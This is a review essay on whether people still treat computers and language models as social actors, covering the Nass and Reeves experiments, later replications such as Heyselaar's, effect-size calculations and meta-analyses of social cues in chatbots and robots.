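# Do people still treat computers as social actors now that language models are fluent?

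## What the original studies claimed and three ways to test it

"Computers are social actors" (CASA) is the claim that people apply social rules such as politeness and reciprocity to computers that show social cues, even though they know computers are not people. A social cue is a feature that people normally encounter in other humans, such as a voice, a name, praise or conversational language. The claim comes from experiments that Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, communication researchers at Stanford University, ran with their students in the 1990s. Much research on chatbots, voice assistants and social robots still starts from this claim.

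*Computers Are Social Actors* (Nass, 1992), the abstract of a seminar talk, is an early statement of the CASA claim. In it, Nass reported that experienced computer users judged machines by rules meant for people, such as the rule that praise of others is more believable than praise of oneself. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) drew on thirty-five studies to claim more broadly that people respond to media in general as they do to real people and places. This "media equation" covers television pictures, screen size and objects that move towards the viewer. CASA is the narrower part of it that concerns machines a user could take for a partner in communication.

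### Crossing out the person

Reeves and Nass described a simple method. They took a finding from social psychology about how people treat each other, such as that people like those who praise them even when the praise is undeserved, and reworded it to replace one of the people with a computer. Then they reran the experiment behind the finding with a computer in that person's role.

In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) used this method. Earlier work had found that a shared label and a shared fate turn strangers into a team. Nass and colleagues tested both with 56 undergraduates, who each worked with a computer. Each student ranked twelve items by their value to someone stranded in the desert, exchanged views on each item with the computer, and then ranked them again. A fixed rule generated the computer's ranking from the student's, so every student faced the same amount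 of disagreement. Some students were told that they and the "blue computer" made up the blue team, while others were told that they were working as individuals. Independently of this, half were told that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and half that only their own work would count.

Expecting a joint evaluation made students feel more like part of a team, think the computer's information was better and friendlier, and move their final rankings further towards the computer's. The team label had no detectable effect on any measure.

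Nass and colleagues concluded that teaming up with a computer has the same effects as teaming up with a human. But no student in the experiment had a human partner. The comparison relied on other published experiments with different tasks, so the study could show that an effect ran in the same direction as it does between people, but not that it was as large. A team label alone did not produce the effects with a computer, although in some of the human studies a badge and a team name had been enough. Nass and colleagues suggested that a label without a shared fate might fail between humans as well. That may be right, but testing it would have required a group of students with human partners.

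### Everyone, automatically

Reeves and Nass concluded that "all people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media." They reported the effect in children, students, business people and technology experts, and held that plain text on an ordinary monitor was enough to produce it. They argued that human brains evolved in a world where anything that behaved socially was a person, and that a few decades of computing are too short to change that. If so, neither a user's experience nor the age of the technology should matter much.

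They allowed an exception for effortful thought. People can treat a machine as a mere tool, but doing so is tiring, and they tend to lapse when something else competes for their attention. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, misreads this passage of the book, quoting it as if the effortful responses were the ones that humanise the machine.

Griffin, in a textbook chapter also called *The Media Equation*, wrote that Reeves and Nass had yet to find a principle of interpersonal communication that did not apply to media. That was generous, given the team label. In *Building a Stronger CASA*, Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) find two conditions for CASA in the work of Nass and his co-authors. The machine must show enough social cues, and people must see it as the source of a message, not just as a carrier, like a telephone. Gambino and colleagues concede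 that nobody has settled how many cues are enough, so a defender of CASA can explain almost any negative result by saying the machine showed too few.

In his 1992 abstract, Nass described his participants' behaviour as anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. By 1996 he and Reeves had rejected that explanation, because the participants did not seem to believe that computers had such qualities. In their best-known experiment, people rated a computer more favourably when that computer itself asked for the rating. The participants all used computers daily, and all of them afterwards denied having changed an answer to be polite. Reeves and Nass believed them and concluded that the behaviour was mindless, meaning that cues trigger it without deliberation and the person would disown it on reflection. A survey that asks people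 whether they treat their chatbot as a person therefore cannot settle whether CASA is true, so the evidence has to come from what people do.

In a review of *The Media Equation*, Dourish accepted the results but doubted that they show people treating media as social actors. He pointed out that he behaves differently depending on whether a colleague's office door is open or shut, but he does not treat the door as a social actor. He also used the participants' denials to support his doubts. If people follow a social rule towards a thing that they know cannot think or take offence, psychologists may have worded the rule wrongly. For example, a habit of agreeing with whoever is asking would produce kind ratings without any concern for feelings.

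### Three comparisons

Studies that cite CASA often test quite different things, and much of the apparent conflict between their results comes from this.

A *cue comparison* tests whether people respond differently to a machine with a social cue than to the same kind of machine without it. Suppose a bank's chatbot gives all its customers the same instructions, but greets half of them by name and the other half not at all. If the greeted customers follow more of the instructions, the cue changed their behaviour. The desert experiment used this method, with the promise of a joint evaluation as the cue.

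An *interviewer comparison* tests whether people rate a machine more kindly when the machine itself asks for the rating. For example, pupils might all take the same lesson on a tablet, after which half grade the lesson on that tablet and half on an identical one across the room. If the average grade is 8 on the tablet that taught the lesson and 7 on the other, the pupils seem to have graded more generously out of politeness to the machine that taught them.

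A *human-machine comparison* tests whether people respond to a machine as they do to a human who behaves the same way. Suppose participants each divide ten euros with an unseen partner. Half are told the partner is a person and half are told it is a program, but the partner's messages are identical in both cases. If participants give the supposed person five euros on average and the supposed program three, they do not treat the two alike.

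Shechtman and Horowitz (2003), in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, ran a test of this last kind. They had 130 students discuss the desert problem by text with a partner whose replies all came from one script. Some students believed the partner was a student in the next room, and the others believed it was a computer program. Those who believed in a human partner wrote longer comments (34.9 words on average against 27.9) and spent more time on them. They also made over four times as many remarks about the relationship, such as compliments, personal disclosures and questions about what the partner thought. Two coders who did not know what each student had been told used the transcripts to identify the student's group correctly 79% of the time.

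In the same experiment, half of the scripts were commanding and half deferential. Students noticed this cue about equally whether they thought they were dealing with a person or a program, but they still put much less into the relationship when they thought it was a program.

The comparisons can give different results because they measure different quantities. If a friendly greeting raises the average gift to a program from two euros to three, while a human stranger gets five, the program passes the cue comparison and fails the human-machine comparison. The reverse would happen if people gave both partners four euros, with or without a greeting. Neither result shows whether anyone would soften a rating to spare the program's feelings.

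Recent studies of language models have found splits of this kind. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 people exchanged personal questions and answers with a partner whose replies came from either humans or a language model. In emotional conversations, the model's replies created more closeness than the humans' did when participants believed a human had written them, but telling participants that their partner was an AI removed this advantage. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) found less fairness, trust and cooperation in money games with 3,552 players when a language model was involved. A user can therefore warm to a chatbot's replies and still treat it less fairly than they would treat a person.

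Across many such studies, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* finds that people act with similar trust towards artificial and human partners, and align with them similarly, but differ in how they perceive them socially, how generous they are to them and how they treat them morally. The finding on trust seems to conflict with the result of Dvorak and colleagues. However, their games involved uses of a language model that affect other people, which differs from trusting a machine on one's own behalf.

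### How large is a difference, and what does its absence prove?

A statistically significant difference is one that chance alone would rarely produce. Whether it is large is a separate matter, for which researchers use an effect size. The usual one here is Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. In the experiment by Shechtman and Horowitz the gap in comment length was 7 words and the pooled standard deviation about 12.7, so

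$$d = \frac{34.9 - 27.9}{12.7} \approx 0.55$$

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Hedges' g is the same measure with a correction for small samples. Even with a medium effect, the two groups overlap a lot. With a d of 0.55, a randomly chosen student who believed their partner was human would write more than a randomly chosen student from the other group only about 65% of the time.

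Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence against an effect than it may seem. Heyselaar planned her study around a true effect of d = 0.5, which a sample of 128 people has an 80% chance of detecting. If the true effect were 0.2, the chance would be only about 20%. Nass and colleagues argued that sample size did not explain why they found no effect of the label, because the test statistics were so low. But with 28 students in each group, the margin of error on d is roughly plus or minus 0.5, so their result excludes a large effect but not a medium one.

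The effect of a small sample depends on the comparison. CASA predicts a difference in cue and interviewer comparisons, so a study too small to detect one can count unfairly against it. In a human-machine comparison, the media equation predicts *no* difference, so a small sample can make it look better supported than it is. To argue that people treat machines and humans alike, a researcher needs an estimate precise enough to exclude any gap that would matter.

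A direct replication repeats the original procedure, as Heyselaar did with the politeness experiment, where she found no difference. A conceptual replication tests the same idea with another procedure or technology. Researchers have tried this with car navigation systems, voice assistants and robots, with mixed results. When a conceptual replication fails, the new procedure may be the reason. Direct replications have less of this problem, but they still have it in this field, because a desktop computer no longer means to its user what it meant in the early 1990s. Heyselaar suggests that her participants may have assumed that the two computers shared data over a network, and so may have given polite answers on both. In that case, she would find no difference even though the participants were being polite.

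### From a text tutor to a language model

The Stanford computers displayed prepared text. In the desert exercise, the remark about the flashlight was the same whatever the student had typed, and in the politeness experiment the tutor's text avoided even the word "I". A language model answers the question the user asked, on almost any subject and in fluent prose. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the original experiments typically consisted of a single session with a fixed-rule machine, whereas current chatbots adapt to a user and keep information between exchanges. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that CASA will hold for language models because they are still new and have richer social cues than a desktop computer. The three comparisons may not support that prediction equally.

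The change also affects what the tests can show. A friendly phrase from a 1990s tutor carried no information about the quality of its facts, so a student who rated the facts higher because of it was responding to the phrase alone. When a language model takes up a detail from the user's question, the user has some reason to take the answer more seriously, so doing so need not be mindless. A clean cue comparison now has to vary a reply's warmth without changing its content, which is hard when one model writes both versions. Human-machine comparisons have become easier to stage. Shechtman and Horowitz had to exclude ten students who suspected that their scripted partner was not a person, while Kleinert and colleagues could present a language model's replies as a human's and found that they created more closeness than replies written by humans.

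## Whether people are polite to computers

People tend to give kinder answers to someone who asks about themselves than to a third party. Reeves and Nass illustrate this with Ed Koch, a mayor of New York who used to ask the public, "How am I doing?" Someone who tells the mayor he is doing well may give a newspaper's pollster a harsher answer. The pollster will also hear a wider range of opinions, because politeness leads everyone who faces the mayor to give much the same compliment. If people follow this rule with computers, their ratings of a computer should be higher and more alike when that computer asks for them than when another interviewer does.

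Nass, Steuer and Tauber first published an experiment on these predictions in 1994. *Are People Polite to Computers?*, by Nass, Moon and Carney, gave a fuller account in 1999. The interviewer comparison comes from this work.

### A tutor that praised itself

Each student worked alone at a computer that showed only text. The experimenter said that the computer would choose twenty facts about American life from a stock of a thousand, based on what the student already knew. After each fact, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, the student rated how much they had known about it on a three-point scale. But everyone saw the same twenty facts in the same order. The pretence was meant to make students feel they were interacting with the computer, not just reading from it.

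The students then took a test of twelve multiple-choice questions, some of which had no correct answer, although the students believed they all did. The computer went through the test question by question, praising its own work as a tutor each time, and told every student that they had answered the same eight questions correctly. The self-praise made it obvious that a high rating would be polite, since a low one would contradict the computer.

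Finally, the students rated the session on twenty-one adjectives, such as "helpful", "fair" and "warm". Ten rated it on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer across the room, and ten on paper. Those who stayed at the same computer gave higher ratings than the other two groups, and their ratings varied less. Nass and his co-authors then repeated the experiment with thirty people and a tutor that spoke, and got the same pattern. According to Reeves and Nass, the voice produced no more politeness than text had.

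The book's account differs in some details. It gives twenty-two people and twenty-two adjectives for the first experiment, and it presents the paper questionnaire as a separate study. The same-computer group gave higher ratings on twenty of the adjectives.

The paper questionnaire dealt with the worry that the second computer's position had lowered the ratings, but the groups still differed in another way. Students who switched to paper or to another machine had to turn away from the screen where they had just read the tutor's praise of itself, while the others stayed where they were. Fresh praise could raise a rating even if students weren't being polite. A group that took a short break and then returned to the same computer would have separated the effect of politeness from the effect of fresh praise.

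Colleagues often raised another objection with Reeves and Nass, that the students might have been being polite to the programmer. They replied that the students who used two computers all assumed one person had programmed both, so anyone who wanted to spare the programmer's feelings would have been equally kind on either machine.

### What ten people per group can show

Heyselaar reports the original comparison between the two computers as a mean rating of 5.6 on the same computer against 4.5 on the other, with a t statistic of 3.5. The t statistic is the difference between the means divided by its standard error, and for two groups of ten it converts to Cohen's d as follows:

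$$d = t\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}} = 3.5\sqrt{\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{10}} \approx 1.6$$

This is twice the conventional threshold for a large effect. If the estimate is right, a randomly chosen student from the same-computer group would give a higher rating than one from the other group about 87% of the time. With so few students, the estimate is very imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 2.6.

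The reported figures are also slightly inconsistent. Twenty people in two groups give 18 degrees of freedom, but Heyselaar's paper reports 17, which would fit a sample of nineteen. She reports a p-value below 0.001, but a t of 3.5 with 17 degrees of freedom gives about 0.003 in a two-tailed test. The mistake could be in either paper. The difference is statistically significant whichever figures are correct, so the sample size is a more serious problem than the arithmetic.

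By the standard that Heyselaar set for her own study, an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level, the smallest effect that two groups of n people each can pick up is roughly

$$d_{\min} \approx (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Ten people per group give 1.25, and an exact calculation for small samples puts it at about 1.3. Few effects in social psychology are anywhere near that large.

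Small studies that find an effect also tend to exaggerate it. With ten people per group, a difference is significant only if d is at least about 0.94. If politeness had a medium true effect, with a d of 0.5, fewer than one in five such experiments would detect it, and every one that did would report an effect nearly twice its real size or larger. The chance of both the text and voice experiments succeeding would be about 3%. So either the effect was very large among Stanford students at the time, or the researchers were lucky, or less successful attempts went unpublished. There is no evidence on record of unpublished attempts, but the published numbers can't rule them out.

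The evidence that ratings varied less on the same computer is even weaker. The researchers calculated how much the students in each group disagreed about each adjective, then compared the groups across the twenty-one adjectives. The average standard deviation was 2.0 on the same computer and 2.5 on the other. This comparison treats the adjectives as independent evidence, although the same ten people supplied all the ratings in each group. One student who disliked everything about the tutor would increase the spread on nearly every adjective.

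### Heyselaar's replication

Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 at Radboud University in the Netherlands, using the original scripts and materials. She had 132 participants, of whom 74 gave their ratings on the computer that had taught them and 58 on an identical one in the next room. Both groups gave a mean rating of 5.7, and d was -0.03. Its standard error follows from the sizes of the groups:

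$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{74}+\frac{1}{58}} \approx 0.175$$

Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval from about -0.37 to 0.31. The data rule out a medium effect but are compatible with a small one of 0.2 or 0.3. The interval does not overlap with that of the original experiment, and the two estimates are about three standard errors apart, which is more than chance would normally produce. The comparison is a little unfair, though, if the original result was published because it was large.

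The second prediction also failed. Ratings varied slightly more on the same computer (average standard deviation 2.2) than on the other one (2.1).

Some differences from the original procedure are unlikely to explain this result. Heyselaar could not obtain the computers the Stanford team used, but the theory does not depend on a particular model of computer. Her second computer was in a separate room, while the original one was across the same room. If anything, the separate room should have made it easier to be frank and so widened the gap.

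It is harder to dismiss Heyselaar's suggestion that participants were polite on both computers because they thought the two shared data. The ratings support it slightly. In the original experiment, the polite rating was 5.6 and the frank one was 4.5, and both of Heyselaar's groups gave 5.7. If politeness had disappeared, we might expect both groups' ratings to be near 4.5. But she compared Dutch students in 2022 with Stanford students thirty years earlier, and the Dutch students may just have liked the lesson more.

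The paper questionnaire could have helped to settle the question, since nobody thinks a sheet of paper sends their answers to a computer. Heyselaar left it out because people may answer differently on paper and on a screen for reasons unrelated to politeness. That concern is fair if paper is the only comparison, but the questionnaire would have been informative alongside a second computer. A lower rating on paper would have left open the possibility that people were polite to both machines, and an equal rating would have counted against it.

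If ratings don't differ between the two groups, it also becomes possible again that the students were being polite to the programmer rather than the computer. Students who wanted to be kind to the researchers, or to whoever wrote the tutor, would have given high ratings in both rooms. Reeves and Nass could set this explanation aside only because their two groups differed.

Heyselaar concludes that CASA "no longer applies" to desktop computers and suggests that the original effect depended on the novelty of a computer that behaved socially. Her data fit that explanation, but they fit equally well with an effect that was always small or absent. Nobody ran the large experiment in the early 1990s that would have been needed to tell these explanations apart.

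### Websites, phones and robots

Before Heyselaar's study, other researchers had already tested whether people rate a machine more kindly when the machine itself asks for the rating, and most had found little evidence that they do. Goldstein and colleagues, for example, reported in 2002 that people were not polite towards small computers. Heyselaar calls her study the first direct replication, which is fair by a strict definition because she reused the original facts, test and instructions, but it gives a misleading picture of the evidence.

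Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula ran the closest earlier test in 2010, with 72 participants. They independently varied whether people gave their evaluation on the same computer or a different one, and on the same website or a different one. Changing the computer made no significant difference, but changing the website did (d = 0.49, 95% interval 0.02 to 0.96). Heyselaar lists this study among those that found a CASA effect. That is correct for websites, but for desktop computers the study found no significant effect, the same result as hers, twelve years before she collected her data. Her larger sample makes that result much firmer, since a comparison with 36 people per group can reliably detect only effects above about d = 0.66.

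The website result is only just significant, but it raises the possibility that by 2010 people may have thought of the site, rather than the computer, as the thing they were dealing with. If so, users who moved to another computer would still have felt they were answering the same site. The same could be true of Heyselaar's experiment, where both computers showed the same program with the same fonts and layout.

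Heyselaar also counts a smartphone experiment by Carolus and colleagues (2018) as a success, and here too the result is mixed. The 108 participants used a phone supplied by the researchers, then rated it on that phone, on another supplied phone or on their own. Ratings given on the two supplied phones did not differ detectably. Participants who answered on their own phone were harsher than those who answered on the phone they were rating (d = 0.57). The researchers had predicted this difference, reasoning that people feel closer to their own phone and so answer more honestly on it. But if participants were being polite to the phone they were rating, they should have been as frank on the other supplied phone as on their own. They may instead have been polite to the researchers, who had supplied both phones, and felt freer to criticize on their own.

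Stronger social cues have not produced clearer results. Hoffmann and colleagues had 63 people talk with Max, a life-sized virtual character, and then rate him on four scales. Some gave their ratings to Max himself, while others filled in a questionnaire, either in the same room or outside it. People rated Max as more competent when he asked for the ratings himself than when they filled in the questionnaire in the same room (d = 0.66), and no other comparison was significant. Comparing Max with two questionnaire groups on four scales takes eight tests. If the tests were independent, at least one would come out significant by chance about a third of the time.

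FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only one attempt to replicate the 1999 paper and records it as failed. The atlas is incomplete, since it omits Heyselaar's study. In the attempt it lists, a 2020 experiment by Leichtmann and Nitsch, 107 students at a university of the German armed forces talked for about a minute and a half with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Pepper asked them about pets and favourite colours, and said it planned to paint the bare laboratory walls glittery pink. The students then gave ratings aloud to Pepper, a different humanoid robot or a tablet computer.

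| Who asked for the rating | Likability of Pepper (1 to 5) | Quality of the conversation (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper | 3.05 | 4.16 |
| Another robot | 2.78 | 4.13 |
| Tablet | 3.09 | 4.36 |

None of the differences between Pepper and the other two was significant. The tablet, which should have drawn the frankest answers, received the highest ratings on both measures. The 95% interval for the difference in likability between Pepper and the other robot runs from -0.07 to 0.88, so students may have been more polite to Pepper, but it would be odd for them to be franker with the other robot than with a tablet.

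The robot experiment was a mild test of politeness. The conversation was short and pleasant, so the students may have had no criticism to hold back. Pepper did not praise itself, and when it collected the ratings it asked about "robot 1" rather than "me". When the researchers asked how much the students had thought about the human behind the machine, the average answer was 3.3 on a five-point scale. By contrast, none of Reeves and Nass's participants said they had considered the programmer.

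Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger (2003) had criticised the original politeness experiment for its small sample of students. They ran three studies on a related question, each with more than a thousand people. They added cues such as pictures and voices to web and telephone surveys to see whether a more human interface would make people present themselves in a better light. Only one effect reached significance across the three studies, and it was very small. Heyselaar cites this work as a test of a text chatbot, but the studies used automated surveys in which participants answered questions about themselves. People may guard their reputation less in front of a machine and still avoid insulting it. Reeves and Nass themselves accepted that people tell the truth about sensitive subjects more readily to a computer than to an interviewer.

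### The missing test with a language model

No published experiment appears to have made this comparison with a language model that asks users to rate its own performance. A modern chatbot shows far more social cues than the Stanford tutor did, and it can ask "Was that helpful?" at the end of a long and friendly exchange, so if people are polite to any machine, they should be polite to this one. The failures with desktop computers and phones therefore do not settle the question for chatbots, although the results with Max and Pepper suggest that more human-like machines do not necessarily get kinder ratings.

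Most users know that they can reach the same chatbot from any device, so moving the test to a second laptop would not give them a different interviewer. An experimenter could divide users into three groups. The chatbot would ask the first group to rate it within the conversation, an assistant with another name and style would ask the second, and the third would fill in a plain form from the research team. The form would address any suspicion among users that the two assistants share data. The second assistant would help to show whether a gap between the ratings given to the chatbot and those on the form comes from politeness or only from the change of format.

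The experimenter would also have to rule out a motive that did not arise in the Stanford study. The Stanford tutor could not respond to a bad rating, but a language model can apologise, argue or change its approach, so a user who expects to keep working with it might rate it highly to avoid the fuss. Participants would therefore have to know that the conversation was over and that the model would never receive their rating. The sample would also have to be large. Heyselaar's data are compatible with effects up to about 0.3, and reliably detecting an effect of that size takes around 175 people per group. An effect of 0.2 takes almost 400.

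Reeves and Nass advised companies not to use the same computer to demonstrate a product and collect opinions about it, because the opinions would be too favourable. They recommended using a paper questionnaire or a different computer, or asking people to compare two products. It is not known whether companies need the same advice when their chatbots ask users to rate them.

### "Please" and "thank you"

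There is more evidence on how people word their requests to chatbots. In *Talking Past the Machine*, Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026) analysed 15,881 conversations between users and ChatGPT, each at least seven turns long, and 10,784 conversations in which pairs of people chatted about general topics. They used software that counts thirty-two verbal markers, including "please", thanks, apologies and hedges such as "perhaps".

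Logs like these record what people type when no experimenter is asking about their manners, but they are less suited to showing whether people are as polite to ChatGPT as to one another. The human pairs were equals chatting about topics such as superheroes, whereas ChatGPT's users were making requests, which call for "please" more than conversation does. Mitiaeva and Xiao recognise this, so they compare the two speakers within each collection rather than the overall levels of politeness across collections.

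In their data, when one person softened a message to another with hedges and similar phrases, the reply tended to be closer to the message in vocabulary, style and tone. When ChatGPT softened its message, the user's next message tended to be slightly less close. This suggests that people do not return a machine's courtesy as they do a person's, but it is only a correlation. ChatGPT may hedge most when it has failed to give users what they wanted, which may lead them to change direction.

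Controlled experiments also suggest that people are less polite to computers than to other people. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Lazebnik and colleagues that tracked the politeness of 1,684 participants over the course of a session. Participants became less polite faster with an AI than with a human partner. A human-like avatar slowed the decline, so a social cue affected how polite people were, even though they still treated the AI differently from a person. Mitiaeva and Xiao also cite research by Lumer and Buschmeier (2023), in which users softened their requests to human partners and were more direct with an AI.

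Speaking to a computer may make people more polite. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, 25 university students were more polite to ChatGPT when they talked to it than when they typed, and they also attributed more consciousness to it. This seems to differ from the Stanford result, where a voice had no additional effect. But Hu and colleagues measured the students' own wording, and people may well use more polite phrases when they speak than when they type, whoever they are addressing. The sample was also small and came from a single university, as Mehta and colleagues point out.

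Polite wording is weaker evidence of social treatment than a biased rating would be, partly because it may be habit. People learn as children to say "please" when they ask for something, and someone who types it to a chatbot may be following that rule regardless of who receives the request. Reeves and Nass might answer that such a habit is what they mean by a mindless response. But the habit supports CASA only if it depends on social cues from the machine, and someone who would also write "please" on an order form is not responding to those cues.

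Another reason for being polite is that it may improve the answers. Mehta and colleagues wrote 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, ranging from deferential to rude, and gave them to five models after polite, rude or no earlier conversation. They then scored the 22,500 answers for qualities such as clarity, depth and relevance to the request. Polite prompts raised the average score by up to 11%, but the best tone varied by language. English prompts did best when they were courteous or direct, Hindi ones when they were deferential, and Spanish ones when they were assertive. The models, among them GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may respond less to tone. But even if politeness no longer helps, a user who says "please" because they have heard it produces better answers is treating the chatbot as a tool.

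Researchers can check a rating for bias by comparing it with what similar people say about the same lesson when the question comes from another source, but they have no such baseline for a "please" in a chat log. An experimenter could create one by telling some users, truthfully, that the system removes courtesies before the request reaches the model. Users who say "please" only to get better answers should then stop. To separate habit from a response to the machine, the experimenter could give half of the remaining users a chatbot with a name and a friendly manner, and the other half a plain text box that returns the same information.

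## Other social responses and what meta-analyses find

CASA also rests on findings other than politeness. Nass and his co-authors reported that people treat a computer as a teammate, return its favours, apply gender stereotypes to its voice, and like it better if its personality resembles their own or if it flatters them. These effects could be real even if people do not rate a computer more favourably when they give the rating on that same computer. But the original evidence for them has some of the same weaknesses as the politeness experiment, including small samples and no human partner for comparison.

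### Teammates, favours and voices

In the desert experiment, the promise of a joint evaluation had large effects. Nass and colleagues reported F statistics, which compare the variation between groups with the variation within them. With 28 students on each side of the comparison, F converts to Cohen's d as follows:

$$d = \sqrt{F\left(\frac{1}{28}+\frac{1}{28}\right)}$$

This gives an effect of 0.94 for feeling part of a team and 0.88 for moving the final ranking towards the computer's. The smallest of the seven effects was 0.59, for how friendly the computer's information seemed, and the largest was 1.41, for cooperation.

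The seven measures overlap, so they are not seven independent confirmations. Two questionnaire items, on wanting to reach agreement with the computer and on responding to its suggestions, counted towards both the cooperation and openness-to-influence scores. The similarity score included how close students thought their final ranking was to the computer's, so it would rise for anyone who had just moved their ranking closer. Nass and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that all the scores might reflect one general feeling about the computer, good or bad, but argue that the correlations were mostly too low for that.

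The students may also just have been trying to protect their grade. Someone who shares an evaluation with the computer has a practical reason to read its arguments carefully and avoid contradicting it, whether or not it feels like a teammate. The team label gave them no such reason and had no effect. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by telling some students that they would share an evaluation with a printed list of rankings. If they moved just as far towards the list, teamwork would not explain the effect.

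Later papers have overstated the result. *The User-In-Context Framework* cites this line of work as evidence of in-group favouritism, but that term normally refers to the effect of belonging to a group, which the label was meant to produce but did not. Xu, Chen and You (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, cite the work as showing a strong preference for collaborating with computers that people see as teammates, although no student in the experiment chose between computers.

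In *How users reciprocate to computers* (1997), Fogg and Nass tested whether people return a computer's favours. Participants first used a computer to search for information. They then had the chance to help a computer build a colour palette suited to human eyes, which meant the dull job of comparing colours. Some worked on the same computer and others on a different one. When the first computer had been helpful, participants who stayed with it did more work than those who switched.

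The different computer is a useful control because a successful search might put people in a good mood and make them more willing to help anyone. It does not rule out a practical motive, however. People whose computer has just found what they wanted have reason to think it is a good machine, and may want to improve it for their own future use. People who return a favour to someone they will never meet again have no such motive, so a stricter test would make it clear that participants will not use the computer again.

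In the experiment on gender, *Are Machines Gender Neutral?* (Nass, Moon and Green, 1997), 40 people worked with computers that spoke with a man's or a woman's recorded voice. Participants gave more weight to praise from a male-voiced computer. They also thought a male-voiced tutor knew more about computers and a female-voiced one more about love and relationships. Eyssel and Hegel (2012) found a similar result for robots without using voices. They showed people pictures of a robot's head with short or long hair, and people thought the short-haired robot was better suited to tasks they associated with men.

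A study with 40 participants, half hearing each voice, can reliably detect only large effects, above about d = 0.9. Even if the effect is real, it may not show that people treat the computer as a social actor. Someone who associates deep voices with technical knowledge could apply that association to a radio advertisement or a recorded announcement without feeling that they are dealing with a partner. Stereotyping shows that a human cue changes how people judge a machine, but it doesn't require them to feel that they owe the machine anything.

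### A job interview with a machine

None of these three experiments included a human partner. Shechtman and Horowitz found that students put less effort into a conversation with a program than into one with a supposed human, but those students were cooperating as equals, by text. It seemed possible that people would treat a machine more like a human if it had power over them.

Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, tested this with a mock job interview. Forty psychology students each answered ten questions played through a loudspeaker. All heard the same recording of a man's voice, filtered so that it could pass for either a person or a machine. The researchers told half of the students that a person was speaking over a limited internet connection, and the other half that an artificially intelligent program was generating the voice. At the end, the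 interviewer accepted or rejected each student according to a preset plan. A hidden camera recorded the students' faces, and two judges coded the tapes without knowing what each student had been told about the interviewer.

Students smiled during an average of 13% of the questions when they thought the interviewer was human and 8% when they thought it was a program (d = 0.69). They also made more effort to fill silences, starting to talk again after a clear stop on 47% of the questions with the supposed human and 28% with the supposed program (d = 0.93). Aharoni and Fridlund interpret both behaviours as the students' attempts to manage the impression they made, which people do when another person's opinion has consequences for them.

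These differences are large, but the selection of measures weakens the evidence for them. The judges coded fifteen kinds of behaviour, and the analysis covers only two. Aharoni and Fridlund set eight aside as exploratory and statistically too weak, and another because the judges disagreed about it. They dropped four more because the scores did not follow the bell-shaped distribution that their test assumed. One of these was politeness, such as saying "thank you", which would have been especially relevant to CASA. They could have analysed it with a rank-based test, which does not assume that distribution.

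Many students also doubted the cover story. Only 7 of the 20 in the "human" group believed the interviewer was human, while 18 of the 20 in the other group believed it was a computer. Such doubt would normally shrink the difference between the groups, so the true difference could be larger. But a student who suspects a trick may also smile or keep talking out of unease, and the experiment cannot rule that out.

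The students, however, rated the interviewer about equally likable and equally expert whether it was described as a human or a computer. In both cases, those it accepted liked it better and felt more excited than those it rejected. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in ratings. Aharoni and Fridlund write that a rejection affected people more when it came from the human, but they found no significant interaction between the interviewer's identity and the decision.

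They note that most earlier studies with a human comparison group had also found weaker social behaviour towards computers. Nass himself co-wrote one of the studies they cite, with Lee in 2002. A survey of how much people like their chatbot could miss this difference entirely if people rate a machine like a person but make less effort with it. That matters for meta-analyses, because many of them consist largely of ratings.

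### What a social cue adds

A meta-analysis combines the effect sizes from many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (2025) has the largest collection of cue comparisons for text chatbots, with 800 effect sizes from 142 published and unpublished papers and 41,642 participants. Each experiment used social cues to make a chatbot more or less human-like and measured users' responses, such as attitudes, perceptions, feelings, rapport, trust and behaviour.

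The average effect was g = 0.36 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.44), which is small but clearly above zero. A randomly chosen user of the more human-like chatbot would respond more favourably than a randomly chosen user of the plainer one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect also varied with the type of response and the circumstances, so a designer cannot assume that adding a name or a friendly phrase to a particular chatbot will produce the average benefit.

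Some responses in this average are also more relevant to CASA than others. If users describe a chatbot as more human-like when it has a human name, they may only have noticed the name. A change in users' behaviour is much better evidence, but the pooled average does not show how much of the effect comes from behaviour.

Xu and colleagues carried out two meta-analyses of robots. They defined robots broadly enough to include chatbots and voice assistants, and covered research up to May 2020. One analysis dealt with social presence, the feeling of being with another social being, and drew on 25 studies with 2,498 participants. The other dealt with trust and drew on 44 studies with 4,147 participants. Xu and colleagues reported correlations (r), which convert to d like this:

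$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

The estimate for social presence was an r of 0.17 to 0.18, or a d of about 0.35 to 0.37. For trust, it was an r of 0.14 to 0.17, or a d of about 0.28 to 0.35. The estimates are ranges because some studies gave no figures for results that were not significant. Counting those results as zero gives the lower estimate, and leaving them out gives the higher one. Both d ranges are close to the 0.36 for text chatbots, although the machines were often very different.

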